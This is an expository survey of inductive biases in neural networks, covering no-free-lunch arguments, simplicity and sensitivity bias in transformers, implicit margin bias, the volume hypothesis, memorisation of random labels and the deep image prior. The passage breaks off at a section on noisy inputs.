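# Inductive biases of learned systems in unstructured and adversarial environments

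## What is an inductive bias, and why does every learner need one?

The inductive bias of a learning system is whatever leads it to prefer one generalisation over others that fit its training data equally well. Any system that learns from examples needs one, because a finite set of examples doesn't determine how to handle cases outside that set. Sometimes an engineer chooses the bias deliberately, such as by fitting a straight line to measurements. In large neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, much of the bias comes from design decisions that people made for other reasons, and researchers have to find out by experiment what it is. The bias may be hard to notice on inputs close to the training data, but it becomes visible when a speech recogniser receives silence, an image classifier receives static, or an opponent searches for a position that a game-playing program will misjudge.

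Tom Mitchell gave the idea its standard form in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), which argued that a learner without any bias cannot generalise. Suppose a program considers every possible rule and discards only those that its examples contradict. For any new case, half of the remaining rules give one answer and half give the other, so the program can only repeat the labels it has already seen. To label new cases, it needs a reason to prefer some rules over others besides their agreement with the examples. Mitchell called any such reason a bias.

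The word "bias" has two other common meanings. In debates about fairness, a biased system is one that treats some groups of people worse than others. In statistics, an estimator is biased if its average over many samples differs from the true value. An inductive bias can lead to either of these but does not have to. For example, a preference for straight lines produces a statistical bias only when the true relation is curved.

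### A worked example with three bits

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the argument with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, and the learner has to predict from these properties whether the oatmeal will be tasty. The three properties give eight kinds of bowl, written 000 to 111, where 1 stands for hot, bright or reeking and 0 for the opposite. A rule labels each kind "tasty" or "not tasty", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, one for each Boolean function of three bits.

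Suppose the learner now tries six kinds of bowl (000, 001, 010, 100, 011 and 101) and finds all six disgusting. Those results eliminate 252 rules. The four that remain differ only on the two kinds it hasn't tried, which are both hot and bright.

| Rule that fits all six bowls | 110 (hot, bright, no smell) | 111 (hot, bright, reeking) |
|---|---|---|
| No bowl is tasty | not tasty | not tasty |
| Only hot, bright, reeking bowls are tasty | not tasty | tasty |
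| Only hot, bright bowls without a smell are tasty | tasty | not tasty |
| All hot, bright bowls are tasty | tasty | tasty |

Suppose the learner guesses that neither of the remaining bowls is tasty. Both guesses are right under the first rule, one is right under the second or third, and neither is right under the fourth. Averaged over the four rules, the learner is right half the time. Every other pair of guesses gets the same average, including the guess that both bowls are tasty, even though the six observed bowls were not. Most people would bet on the first rule, perhaps with good reason, but that reason has to come from something other than the six observations.

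A bigger sample does not change this. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show that with n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and for any unseen input exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each label. In the oatmeal example, four functions fit, and two of them give each answer to each open question. In the paper's example, the inputs and outputs are the numbers 0 to 18, and a function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Nearly everyone guesses that it sends each number to itself, including 0. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, also fits the three observations and sends 0 to 9.

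### The no-free-lunch theorem and the reply to it

In the oatmeal case, whatever labels the six bowls have, four rules fit them, and the average accuracy on the other two bowls is one half. Every learner's average accuracy over all 256 rules is therefore also one half. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved the general result that if every labelling of the inputs is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same expected error on inputs outside the training set. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) also shows that for any two algorithms A and B, there are loosely "as many" target functions on which A does better as there are on which B does better. Even cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some of the data and choosing the method that predicts it best, does no better on average than choosing the method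 that predicts it worst.

The tie between learners depends on giving all 256 rules equal weight in the average. This amounts to labelling each bowl with a coin flip, so earlier labels carry no information about the next one, and it is unsurprising that all learners do equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an early response to Wolpert, by Rao and colleagues, which called such a world "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, because nobody has given a reason for the equal weights. They keep the weaker claim that, for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This claim needs no average and is enough to support Mitchell's point.

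Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, use Kolmogorov complexity to measure how far real data are from random. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs it. Almost all strings are nearly incompressible. At most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of the strings of a given length have a program at least k bits shorter than the string, which for k = 11 is less than one in a thousand. A learning problem drawn uniformly at random will therefore almost certainly contain no pattern to learn. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in real datasets, the compressed files were far smaller than random labels would require, even counting the size of the network.

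Goldblum and colleagues then deliberately tested convolutional networks on data without spatial structure. These networks are built for images and look for the same small patterns at every position. The researchers gave them tables of data from domains such as click prediction and airline delays, with each column turned into a pixel. The networks still predicted well. A mathematical bound on their error, computed only from their fit to the training data and their compressed size, was close to their actual error. The researchers conclude that real problems share a good deal of structure, and that one learner that can represent many functions but prefers simple ones (a preference known as simplicity bias) can serve many tasks.

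*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) had already pointed out that knowing real problems are not uniformly distributed does not alone tell anyone which algorithm to use. Performance depends on how well an algorithm is aligned with the problems it meets, and somebody has to show that alignment. The experiments on tables and images show some, but only for the datasets they used. Past success cannot formally justify a bias for future problems, because choosing a bias from past problems is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution, in which each creature is born wired to compute one function and dies at its first wrong answer. If the original population contains all functions in equal numbers, the survivors of three days of selection do no better than chance on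 the fourth.

The word "simple" is also a problem, because program length depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference counts as a preference for short descriptions in some code. Classical learning theory does have theorems that connect simplicity with good generalisation, but they concern the whole class of functions a learner can choose from. If that class is not too flexible, error on the training data is a fair guide to error on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that no such theorem covers the simplicity of the one function the learner ends up with. These objections don't undo Goldblum's measurements, but they do mean that the usefulness of a preference for simple functions is an empirical question, and a preference that works well on familiar data could work badly elsewhere.

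### Hard restrictions and soft preferences

A learner can have a bias because it cannot represent some functions, or because it favours some of the functions it can represent. Suppose one oatmeal learner can express only rules that use one property or none, such as "all hot bowls are tasty" or "no bowl is tasty". After six bad bowls, "no bowl is tasty" is the only one of its rules that still fits. A second learner can express all 256 rules but tries the shortest first, and it reaches the same answer. If the hot, bright, reeking bowl then turns out to be delicious, the second learner switches to a longer rule, while the first has no rule that fits.

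Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that soft preferences are usually better than hard restrictions. In curve fitting, for example, one can guard against wild curves with a hard restriction that allows only low-degree polynomials, or with a soft preference that allows terms up to the fifteenth power but penalises higher powers more. The penalised polynomial becomes a line when the data lie on one, but can still bend when a complicated curve is needed. In Wilson's tests on three problems, it did as well as or better than both a second-degree polynomial and an unpenalised fifteenth-degree one, whatever the amount of training data. The same choice exists for networks, where a convolutional design forces the network to treat all positions in an image alike, whereas a more general network could merely be penalised for treating them differently. Wilson cites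 earlier work in which a soft preference for symmetry often matched a built-in one when the data were exactly symmetric, and clearly beat it when they were only roughly so.

In large networks, soft biases seem to matter more than hard ones. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to critics about what language models can teach linguists, note that the preferences such networks have among the functions they can represent influence their inductive biases more than the outer limits of what they can represent. In practice, a preference that no data can override can be hard to tell from a restriction. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn observe that a training procedure may only ever reach some of the functions that a network could in principle express.

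### Where a network's bias comes from

A neural network is a function made of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. The connections between units have adjustable numbers called weights, and the layout of units and connections is called the network's architecture. Training usually means gradient descent, in which the computer calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error on the training data, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. Developers often train in two stages. Pretraining uses a large general dataset, such as text from the web, and fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific one.

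*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) lists three sources of inductive bias: the architecture, the training algorithm and the training data. The architecture fixes which functions the network can represent and makes some easier to reach than others. Many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, and gradient descent determines which of them the network ends up with.

Data belong on this list, even though a bias is supposed to settle what the data leave open, because people shape data to instil preferences. For example, they may add a mirrored copy of every photograph so that the network learns to ignore the difference between left and right. When training has two stages, data from the first also create a bias in the second. A language model begins fine-tuning with preferences from its earlier training, and these help determine which of the many rules that fit a few thousand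 new examples it learns.

### What ordinary tests leave hidden

The usual measure of a trained model is test accuracy, its share of correct answers on examples that the developers kept out of training. Those examples normally come from the same source as the training data, and the theory behind the measure assumes that old and new cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Under that assumption, test accuracy is a good estimate of future performance, but it is a poor guide to inductive bias. If the kitchen serves only the six familiar kinds of oatmeal, all four surviving rules will always score 100 per cent, and only a test on a hot, bright bowl can distinguish them.

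Real networks behave in much the same way. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, Google's pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard evaluation set. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

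The copies had the same pretraining and fine-tuning data, and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the random batching of examples. According to a later analysis, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that did relatively well on a wider set of such pairs used syntax. The others relied on something close to a bag of words, which records which words occur but not their order. The two strategies seldom give different answers on ordinary test sentences.

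Researchers call this situation underspecification. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) raises the same problem for medical imaging, where models with similar validation accuracy can perform substantially differently on data from elsewhere. One copy of BERT that ignores word order is weak evidence about the bias of its training recipe, because another copy from the same recipe may not ignore it. Learning about the recipe requires many runs, or training on many small datasets and checking how the model extrapolates from each. McCoy and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning has many possible solutions and that a learner with weak biases favors none of them, so chance determines which one it reaches.

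Inputs can fall outside the training distribution in several ways. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives later, such as scans from a new hospital. Unstructured input, such as noise, silence, a blank image or an almost empty prompt, lacks the regularities that the task depends on. It may have no correct answer, since static is neither a cat nor a dog, but researchers can still study which answer the model gives. Adversarial input is chosen by an opponent or a search procedure to make the model err. Looking for such input is a direct way to find where the function the network learned differs from the one its designers wanted.

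The no-free-lunch theorem does not predict any of these failures. It concerns whole tasks that a learner cannot master, which Goldblum and colleagues distinguish from particular inputs on which a trained model goes wrong. A network can learn its task very well and still produce a strange output when given static. That output depends on the network's biases, which cannot be derived from a counting argument.

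## Which biases do architecture and training build in before the data are seen?

A network computes some function even before training, when its weights are random. Researchers can study part of its inductive bias without any training data by drawing many sets of random weights and recording which functions result. In the networks they have sampled this way, a small number of simple functions turn up repeatedly. If every function turned up equally often, the architecture would favour none of them, and any preference would have to come from the training procedure or the data.

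### Random weights mostly give simple functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) gave an early demonstration of such a bias. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights, θ, the function f_θ that the network computes with them. Many settings give the same function, and the larger a function's share of the weight space, the more likely random weights are to produce it.

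The main experiment used a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one binary output. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the researchers checked that the network can express almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings. Some functions appeared very often, whereas a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies fit Zipf's law, under which the probability of the r-th most common function is proportional to 1/r. According to the fitted law, the most common function has a probability of about 1 per cent, and the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The sample covers only the top of that range, so the rest is extrapolation.

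The frequent functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which means that their lists of outputs compress well. Frequency also went with short logical formulas and with low sensitivity. Valle Pérez and colleagues connect these results to a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability of drawing the function f, K(f) approximates its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the ceiling on the probability by a constant factor. The bound does not prove that a network has a simplicity bias, only what form the bias will take if it exists, so the case for it rests on the sampling.

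A constant function shows why simple functions can occupy so much of the space of possible weights. If the last unit has a large negative offset, the output is 0 for every input, and it stays 0 under almost any small change to the other weights. A complicated function requires many weights to have values that work together.

The simplicity bias depends on the scale of the random initial weights as well as the architecture. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) increased this scale until deep networks entered a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Even at eight times the standard scale, a given simple function was much more likely than a given complex one. But the number of functions doubles with each bit of complexity, so simple functions make up most random draws only if the probability of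 each function at least halves with every added bit. In the chaotic regime, the probability fell more slowly than this, so most random draws were complex.

### Sensitivity, worked out for three bits

Sensitivity is easier to calculate by hand than compression as a measure of simplicity. The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. The table compares three functions of three bits. One copies the first bit, one outputs the majority value, and parity indicates whether the number of ones is even or odd.

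| Input | First bit | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 or 111 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Each of the other six | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average over all eight | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

For majority, no single flip changes the output when all three bits agree, but two of the three possible flips change it when the bits split two to one. The average is therefore (2 × 0 + 6 × 2)/8 = 1.5. The differences in average sensitivity between the three functions grow with input length. With 101 bits, the average is still 1 for the first-bit function, but about 8 for majority and 101 for parity.

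In the oatmeal problem from the previous section, a learner that prefers low sensitivity would predict that both untried bowls are disgusting. Of the four rules that fit the six bad bowls, "no bowl is tasty" has the lowest average sensitivity, 0. The two rules under which exactly one kind of bowl is tasty have 0.75, and "all hot, bright bowls are tasty" has 1.

### Why transformers favour low sensitivity

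The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has this bias more strongly than the recurrent networks that preceded it, which read their input one item at a time. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, sampled random networks of both kinds. Even 12-layer transformers computed mostly low-sensitivity functions, much more so than single-layer recurrent networks. Parity took up a significant part of the recurrent networks' weight space, which may help explain why they learn it more easily.

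Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difference to the way a transformer combines information. Its central operation, attention, computes a weighted average over all input positions for each position. If the weights are roughly equal, flipping one bit in a string of n bits changes the average by only about 1/n. Flipping any single bit reverses the parity, so the network has to amplify this small change enough to reverse its output.

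Layer normalisation divides the numbers at each position by their standard deviation, so it can turn a tiny difference into a large one when the standard deviation is close to zero. Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer needs either large weights or strong amplification of this kind to compute a sensitive function. For parity, the requirement grows with the length of the input. Copying the first bit is easier because attention can focus mostly on one position. Majority needs strong amplification only when the input has nearly equal numbers of zeros and ones.

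Strong amplification makes a solution fragile, since a small change to the weights can disturb the near-zero standard deviation that it depends on. Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility, called sharpness, as the average squared change in the output after a small random change to the weights. They prove that for very long inputs it is at least

(average sensitivity)/(2n) − (a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider),

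and that the 2 drops out when the outputs are exactly +1 or −1. Parity has average sensitivity n, so in a wide network the bound is close to 1, however small the change to the weights. A squared change of 1 is what results if an answer of +1 or −1 falls to 0, which carries no information. For majority and the first bit, the bound goes to zero as n grows.

A transformer that computes parity on long inputs occupies an isolated point in weight space, and nearby weights compute functions that are much less sensitive to changes in the input. Random initialization almost never lands on such a point. Gradient descent also tends to settle in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less.

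Hahn and Rofin tested the theory on strings of 4 to 30 bits, training ten networks for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits. They also trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function. The transformers learned a function less sensitive than the true one, and its sensitivity fell as the training set shrank.

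Parity becomes easy if the transformer can write down intermediate results, outputting the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each answer then depends only on the previous answer and one new bit, and sharpness stayed low even for strings of around 300 bits. The difficulty therefore lies in computing parity in a single pass. The theorem covers only encoders, in which every position can draw on every other, while most language models let a position draw only on earlier ones. It also describes the loss landscape around a solution without proving which path training takes through it.

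### Functions with no room in weight space

Average sensitivity can hide a lot of variation between inputs, so *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole distribution of sensitivities. It looks especially at zero-sensitivity strings, which are inputs for which no single bit flip changes the output. Parity has none, because flipping any bit changes the output. FIRST, which copies the first bit, also has none, because flipping that bit changes the output. Majority has exponentially many, because only nearly tied inputs are sensitive.

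Their main theorem concerns a transformer with L layers, D numbers at each position and weights drawn at random. With probability 1, the function it computes has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

zero-sensitivity strings of length N, for every sufficiently large N. The proof shows that the settings with extreme amplification fill only a small volume of weight space. For most settings, one flipped bit in a long string moves the network's score too little to change a confident answer. The weights that compute parity or FIRST at all lengths therefore have zero volume, just as a line has zero area. The abundance of zero-sensitivity strings is also more than chance would produce. A function chosen by coin flips has at least one such string with a probability of only about 63 per cent.

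This version of the theorem is less restrictive because it omits the small constant that programmers in practice add to the denominator in layer normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues show that with any such constant, a fixed transformer cannot compute any non-constant function of bits with a fixed margin of confidence at all input lengths.

The researchers describe both parity and FIRST as "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs. But when they trained transformers on 100-bit strings, every model learned FIRST and majority perfectly, while the models trained on parity failed. They attribute the mismatch for FIRST to the theorem applying only to "sufficiently large" input lengths. By their formula, an encoder the size of Meta's language model LLaMA 7B, with 4,096 numbers per position and 32 layers, would require about N⁵⁹ zero-sensitivity strings, where N is the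 input length in bits. That is more than the total number of strings at any practical length below about 535 bits, so the guarantee cannot apply to inputs shorter than that, and it may begin only at much greater lengths.

The score advantage that attention needs to focus on a single position also grows slowly with input length. For the first of N bits to receive half of the total attention weight when all other positions have equal scores, its score must exceed theirs by the natural logarithm of N − 1. This margin is about 4.6 for 100 bits and 13.8 for a million. A model with fixed weights must therefore fail eventually as the input grows, but it can work over a very wide range of lengths.

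Extending the result from random weights to learning also requires assuming that training is exact Bayesian updating, under which a function that starts with zero probability keeps zero probability. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that this is only roughly true. Their theorem is strong evidence about what random transformers compute, but the failure on parity is better evidence about what training finds, because it is supported by average sensitivity, the new theorem and the experiments.

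### Slow waves and local filters

For networks with continuous inputs, researchers often describe simplicity in terms of frequency. One can write a function as a sum of slow waves, which change the output gradually as the input changes, and fast waves, which change it abruptly. Networks tend to favour the slow waves, and this tendency is called spectral bias. For example, a network trained on points from a smooth curve with a fine ripple on top typically fits the curve first and the ripple much later.

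Hahn and Rofin point out that low sensitivity is the counterpart of spectral bias for strings of bits. If +1 and −1 stand for the two values of a bit, parity is simply the product of all the bits, and any function is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of them. A parity over a larger subset corresponds to a faster wave. Majority of three bits, for instance, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The average sensitivity is the sum, over all terms, of the squared coefficient times the number of bits in the term. Here that gives 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5, the same value as in the table.

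Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, looked for a similar preference in CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text. They blended one picture into another in one frequency band at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. One convolutional version of CLIP was 1.59 times as sensitive to the low band as to the high band. Smoothing the function that each unit applies raised the ratio to 2.42, almost entirely by reducing sensitivity to the high band. A larger convolutional version followed the same trend less regularly. This is indirect evidence for spectral bias, because it concerns frequency within a picture rather than frequency in the function from pictures to outputs, but it comes from much larger models than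 most work on the subject.

Convolutional networks also have a bias that is visible in their design. Each unit in a convolutional layer receives input only from a small patch of the image, and all positions share the same weights. The networks in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) begin with a convolutional layer that applies six filters, each three by three pixels, to an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The layer has 54 weights and produces 4,704 outputs. A layer that connected every pixel to every output would need 3,687,936 weights.

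Locality prevents the first layer from comparing pixels in opposite corners of the image. With weight sharing, a filter that learns to detect an edge in one place detects it everywhere, so the network does not need separate examples for each position. Both are hard restrictions on the first layer, but the network as a whole is less restricted because later layers cover larger areas and the final layers in this design connect to every position. This may partly explain why the convolutional networks of Goldblum and colleagues could still predict well from tables with no spatial structure.

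### Gradient descent and the widest margin

Training also adds biases. The best-understood case is a linear classifier, which multiplies the numbers in each input by a list of weights w, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. If one choice of w classifies every training example correctly, so do infinitely many others, and neither the architecture nor the data singles one out. Pakman and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Soudry and colleagues that gradient descent nevertheless approaches the separator with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example.

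In symbols, let xᵢ be the i-th example and yᵢ its label, +1 or −1. The widest-margin solution ŵ is the w that solves

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i,

and under the usual logistic loss, the weights w(t) after t steps of gradient descent satisfy

w(t)/‖w(t)‖ → ŵ/‖ŵ‖ as t → ∞.

The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. For a solution that meets the constraints exactly, it equals 1/‖w‖, so the smallest weights give the widest margin.

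Once every example is on the correct side of the boundary, larger weights can always reduce the loss further, so the weights never stop growing. Each example's contribution to the loss shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary, so nearly all of the remaining loss eventually comes from the nearest examples, and each step mainly pushes the boundary away from them.

Suppose a bowl of oatmeal at 20 degrees is disgusting and one at 60 degrees is tasty. Any threshold between those temperatures fits. If the classifier receives the temperature and a constant input of 1, the widest-margin weights are 0.05 and −2, which give the two bowls scores of −1 and +1 and put the threshold at 40 degrees. Adding a disgusting bowl at 5 degrees and a tasty one at 90 would not move the threshold, because neither is close to it.

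This implicit bias comes from training alone, since the classifier could represent every other threshold equally well. It is harder to say which solutions gradient descent tends to find in a deep network. As *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) notes, most of the theory covers only simplified cases such as linear models and two-layer networks. But experiments support a similar effect. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that networks trained by gradient descent had wider margins than randomly sampled networks and generalised significantly better. The same implicit bias can also harm robustness, as the section on adversarial inputs discusses.

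### Changing the bias by changing one curve

If the simplicity bias comes from design choices, a different design should weaken it. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this by changing the activation function, the curve each unit applies to its total input. The usual choice, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative totals and leaves positive ones unchanged. They replaced the ReLU with a curve made of straight segments between about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a new network with the current curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on data the inner loop had not used. Teney and colleagues then froze the curve and trained fresh networks with it.

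For classifying images, the learned curves were hardly better than the ReLU, and a search that started from a ReLU arrived at something close to the GELU, a smooth variant that is already popular. The learned curves gave clear gains when the network had to output the class of the same images as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing among ten labels. In that task, the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 datasets of tables, ordinary networks did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds, and the learned curves closed the gap. Networks with a learned curve also mastered modular addition, which wraps around like a clock, about ten times faster. In another test, changing the curve shifted which of two competing features a network relied on, which the section on shortcuts discusses.

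These results suggest that the simplicity bias is not always an advantage. The ReLU suits image classification well, perhaps because researchers refined network designs largely on such tasks. But the experiments used small, plain networks, and it was unclear whether the results would extend to transformers, which people now use for a wide range of tasks.

In a follow-up, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly optimised the curves inside small transformers. On algorithmic tasks including addition, copying and checking whether parentheses balance, the new designs often learned much faster and gave more consistent results across runs. Four-digit addition took a third to a half of the usual number of training steps. But a design that suited one algorithmic task usually helped little with another, and many did worse than a standard transformer.

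On language and computer code, the gains were small and transferred better from one dataset to another. On simple children's stories, the change in next-token accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.1 percentage points to a gain of 2.4, depending on model size. Code benefited somewhat more than ordinary prose. A single transformer bias thus seems to work fairly well for different kinds of text, while arithmetic and copying need a different one. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers acknowledge that the differences may vanish with more data.

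### Does the simplicity come from the parameterisation or the optimiser?

One explanation is that networks learn simple functions because these fill most of the weight space, so almost any method of finding weights that fit the data would find a simple function. Another is that gradient descent itself selects solutions that generalise well. A direct way to compare the two is to train without gradients, by drawing random weights until a set fits the training data. The volume hypothesis is the claim that networks found this way generalise about as well as those trained by gradient descent.

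Experiments have given conflicting answers about whether the optimiser is the source of the bias. Peleg and Hein found that making networks wider improved the results of gradient descent but had little effect on randomly sampled networks, which suggests the bias comes from the optimiser. They could only use tasks with two classes and, according to Pakman and colleagues, at most 32 training examples, because random guessing takes too long with more. A study with larger datasets, which estimated volumes of parameter space indirectly, found that typical networks that fit the data often did as well as trained ones.

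Pakman and colleagues tried to reconcile these findings by covering the range in between. They restricted each weight to +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite, though enormous. Their algorithm moves through these networks by flipping a few weights at a time, and it increasingly avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. How strongly it must avoid each combination to visit them all equally gives an estimate of how many networks have that combination. A single estimate took up to four weeks of computing. The results for their simplest network, on pictures of handwritten digits, were as follows.

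| Training images | Test accuracy, typical random network that fits the data | Test accuracy, gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

With three images of each digit, the random networks did far better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so the parameterisation contributes to accuracy even with so little data. Gradient descent doubled their accuracy. Its advantage shrank with more data in most of the comparisons, which covered three networks and two datasets. It did not always shrink; for a deeper network on the digits, for example, it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. At 600 images, gradient descent was still ahead by between 5 and 14 points in every case. It is not known whether the gap would eventually close, or whether it would look the same with ordinary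 continuous weights.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified model that reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements by multiplying several matrices together. They proved that random guessing generalises worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than weights drawn without looking at the data. Adding more matrices has the opposite effect, and random guessing approaches perfect generalisation. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments. At least in this model, the optimiser is therefore needed more as width grows and less as depth grows.

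Teney and colleagues (2025) favour the parameterisation as the source of the bias, because changing the activation function alone changed the bias. They also moved the weights of trained networks in random directions and found that the networks around the best one computed even more complex functions than it did. These results are good evidence that the architecture can set the level of complexity, but they do not rule out a role for the optimiser, since all of the networks came from gradient descent.

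The parameterisation seems to explain why simple functions are favoured so strongly before training begins, while gradient descent explains much of the accuracy beyond that, especially when data are scarce. The two effects are hard to separate. In Hahn and Rofin's account of parity, the architecture places sensitive functions at sharp, isolated points in parameter space, and gradient descent tends to move away from them towards flatter regions.

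## What do networks learn when the training data are noisy or random?

Large networks can easily fit random labels, which follow no rule and so can only be reproduced by memorising each example. Any preference these networks have for simple functions therefore can't be explained by an inability to fit complicated ones. To find their biases, we have to look at what they learn first, and at what they learn when noise hides part of the pattern.

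### Networks can memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained ordinary image classifiers without changing any settings. A small version of Google's Inception network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78 per cent on test images, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100 per cent in training, but scored 85.75 per cent on the test images. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reproduced 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

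The networks still fitted the labels when the researchers replaced the photographs with random pixels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learned whatever pattern remained and memorised the labels that didn't fit it.

These results undermined the classical explanation that networks generalise because the class of functions they can represent is not too flexible. Rademacher complexity, one measure of that flexibility, is how well the functions can match random labels, and for these networks it is close to its maximum. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, networks that could in effect represent only simple functions would have failed to fit the random labels. Explicit safeguards against memorisation do not explain the generalisation either. When Zhang and colleagues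 removed the two safeguards they tested on Inception, its test accuracy with true labels fell only from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that the networks have ample capacity and that any bias towards functions that generalise must be a soft preference, but it does not identify that preference.

### Convolutional networks reproduce pictures before noise

A direct look at one such preference came from Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*. They gave a convolutional network a fixed block of random numbers, z, as input and adjusted its weights, θ, until its output matched a single target image, x₀. In symbols, gradient descent minimised

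‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖².

People often call this network untrained because its only training data is the target image, but training still adjusts its roughly two million weights to fit that image.

One experiment compared how quickly a network fits four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the same photograph with its pixels scrambled, and pure noise. The error fell much faster for the first two than for the others. The scrambled photograph has the same pixel values as the original, so the difference must come from their arrangement. Given enough steps, the network can fit almost any image, including noise.

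Because of this order of learning, stopping training early can clean up a picture. In one example, the network had removed most of the compression artefacts from a damaged picture after 2,400 steps, but had reproduced them by 50,000 steps. On nine noisy colour photographs, the method's best version scored 31.0 on a standard measure of fidelity. Two established methods that also need no training images scored 30.3 and 31.4.

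Chakrabarty and Maji (2019) report in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* that the network fits low frequencies first, so early stopping works like a filter that removes fine detail. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) proves a version of this effect for a simple convolutional network. The bias also depends on the network's design. When Ulyanov and colleagues used the method to fill in missing parts of pictures, deeper networks did better, but connections that skip layers, which are useful in image recognition, made the results much worse.

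The networks in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues could fit training images made of random pixels because a classifier only has to tell its inputs apart. Random images may even be easier to tell apart than photographs of the same class. A network that has to output noise must get every pixel right, and it can't infer a pixel from its neighbours.

### Noisy inputs can change the best answer

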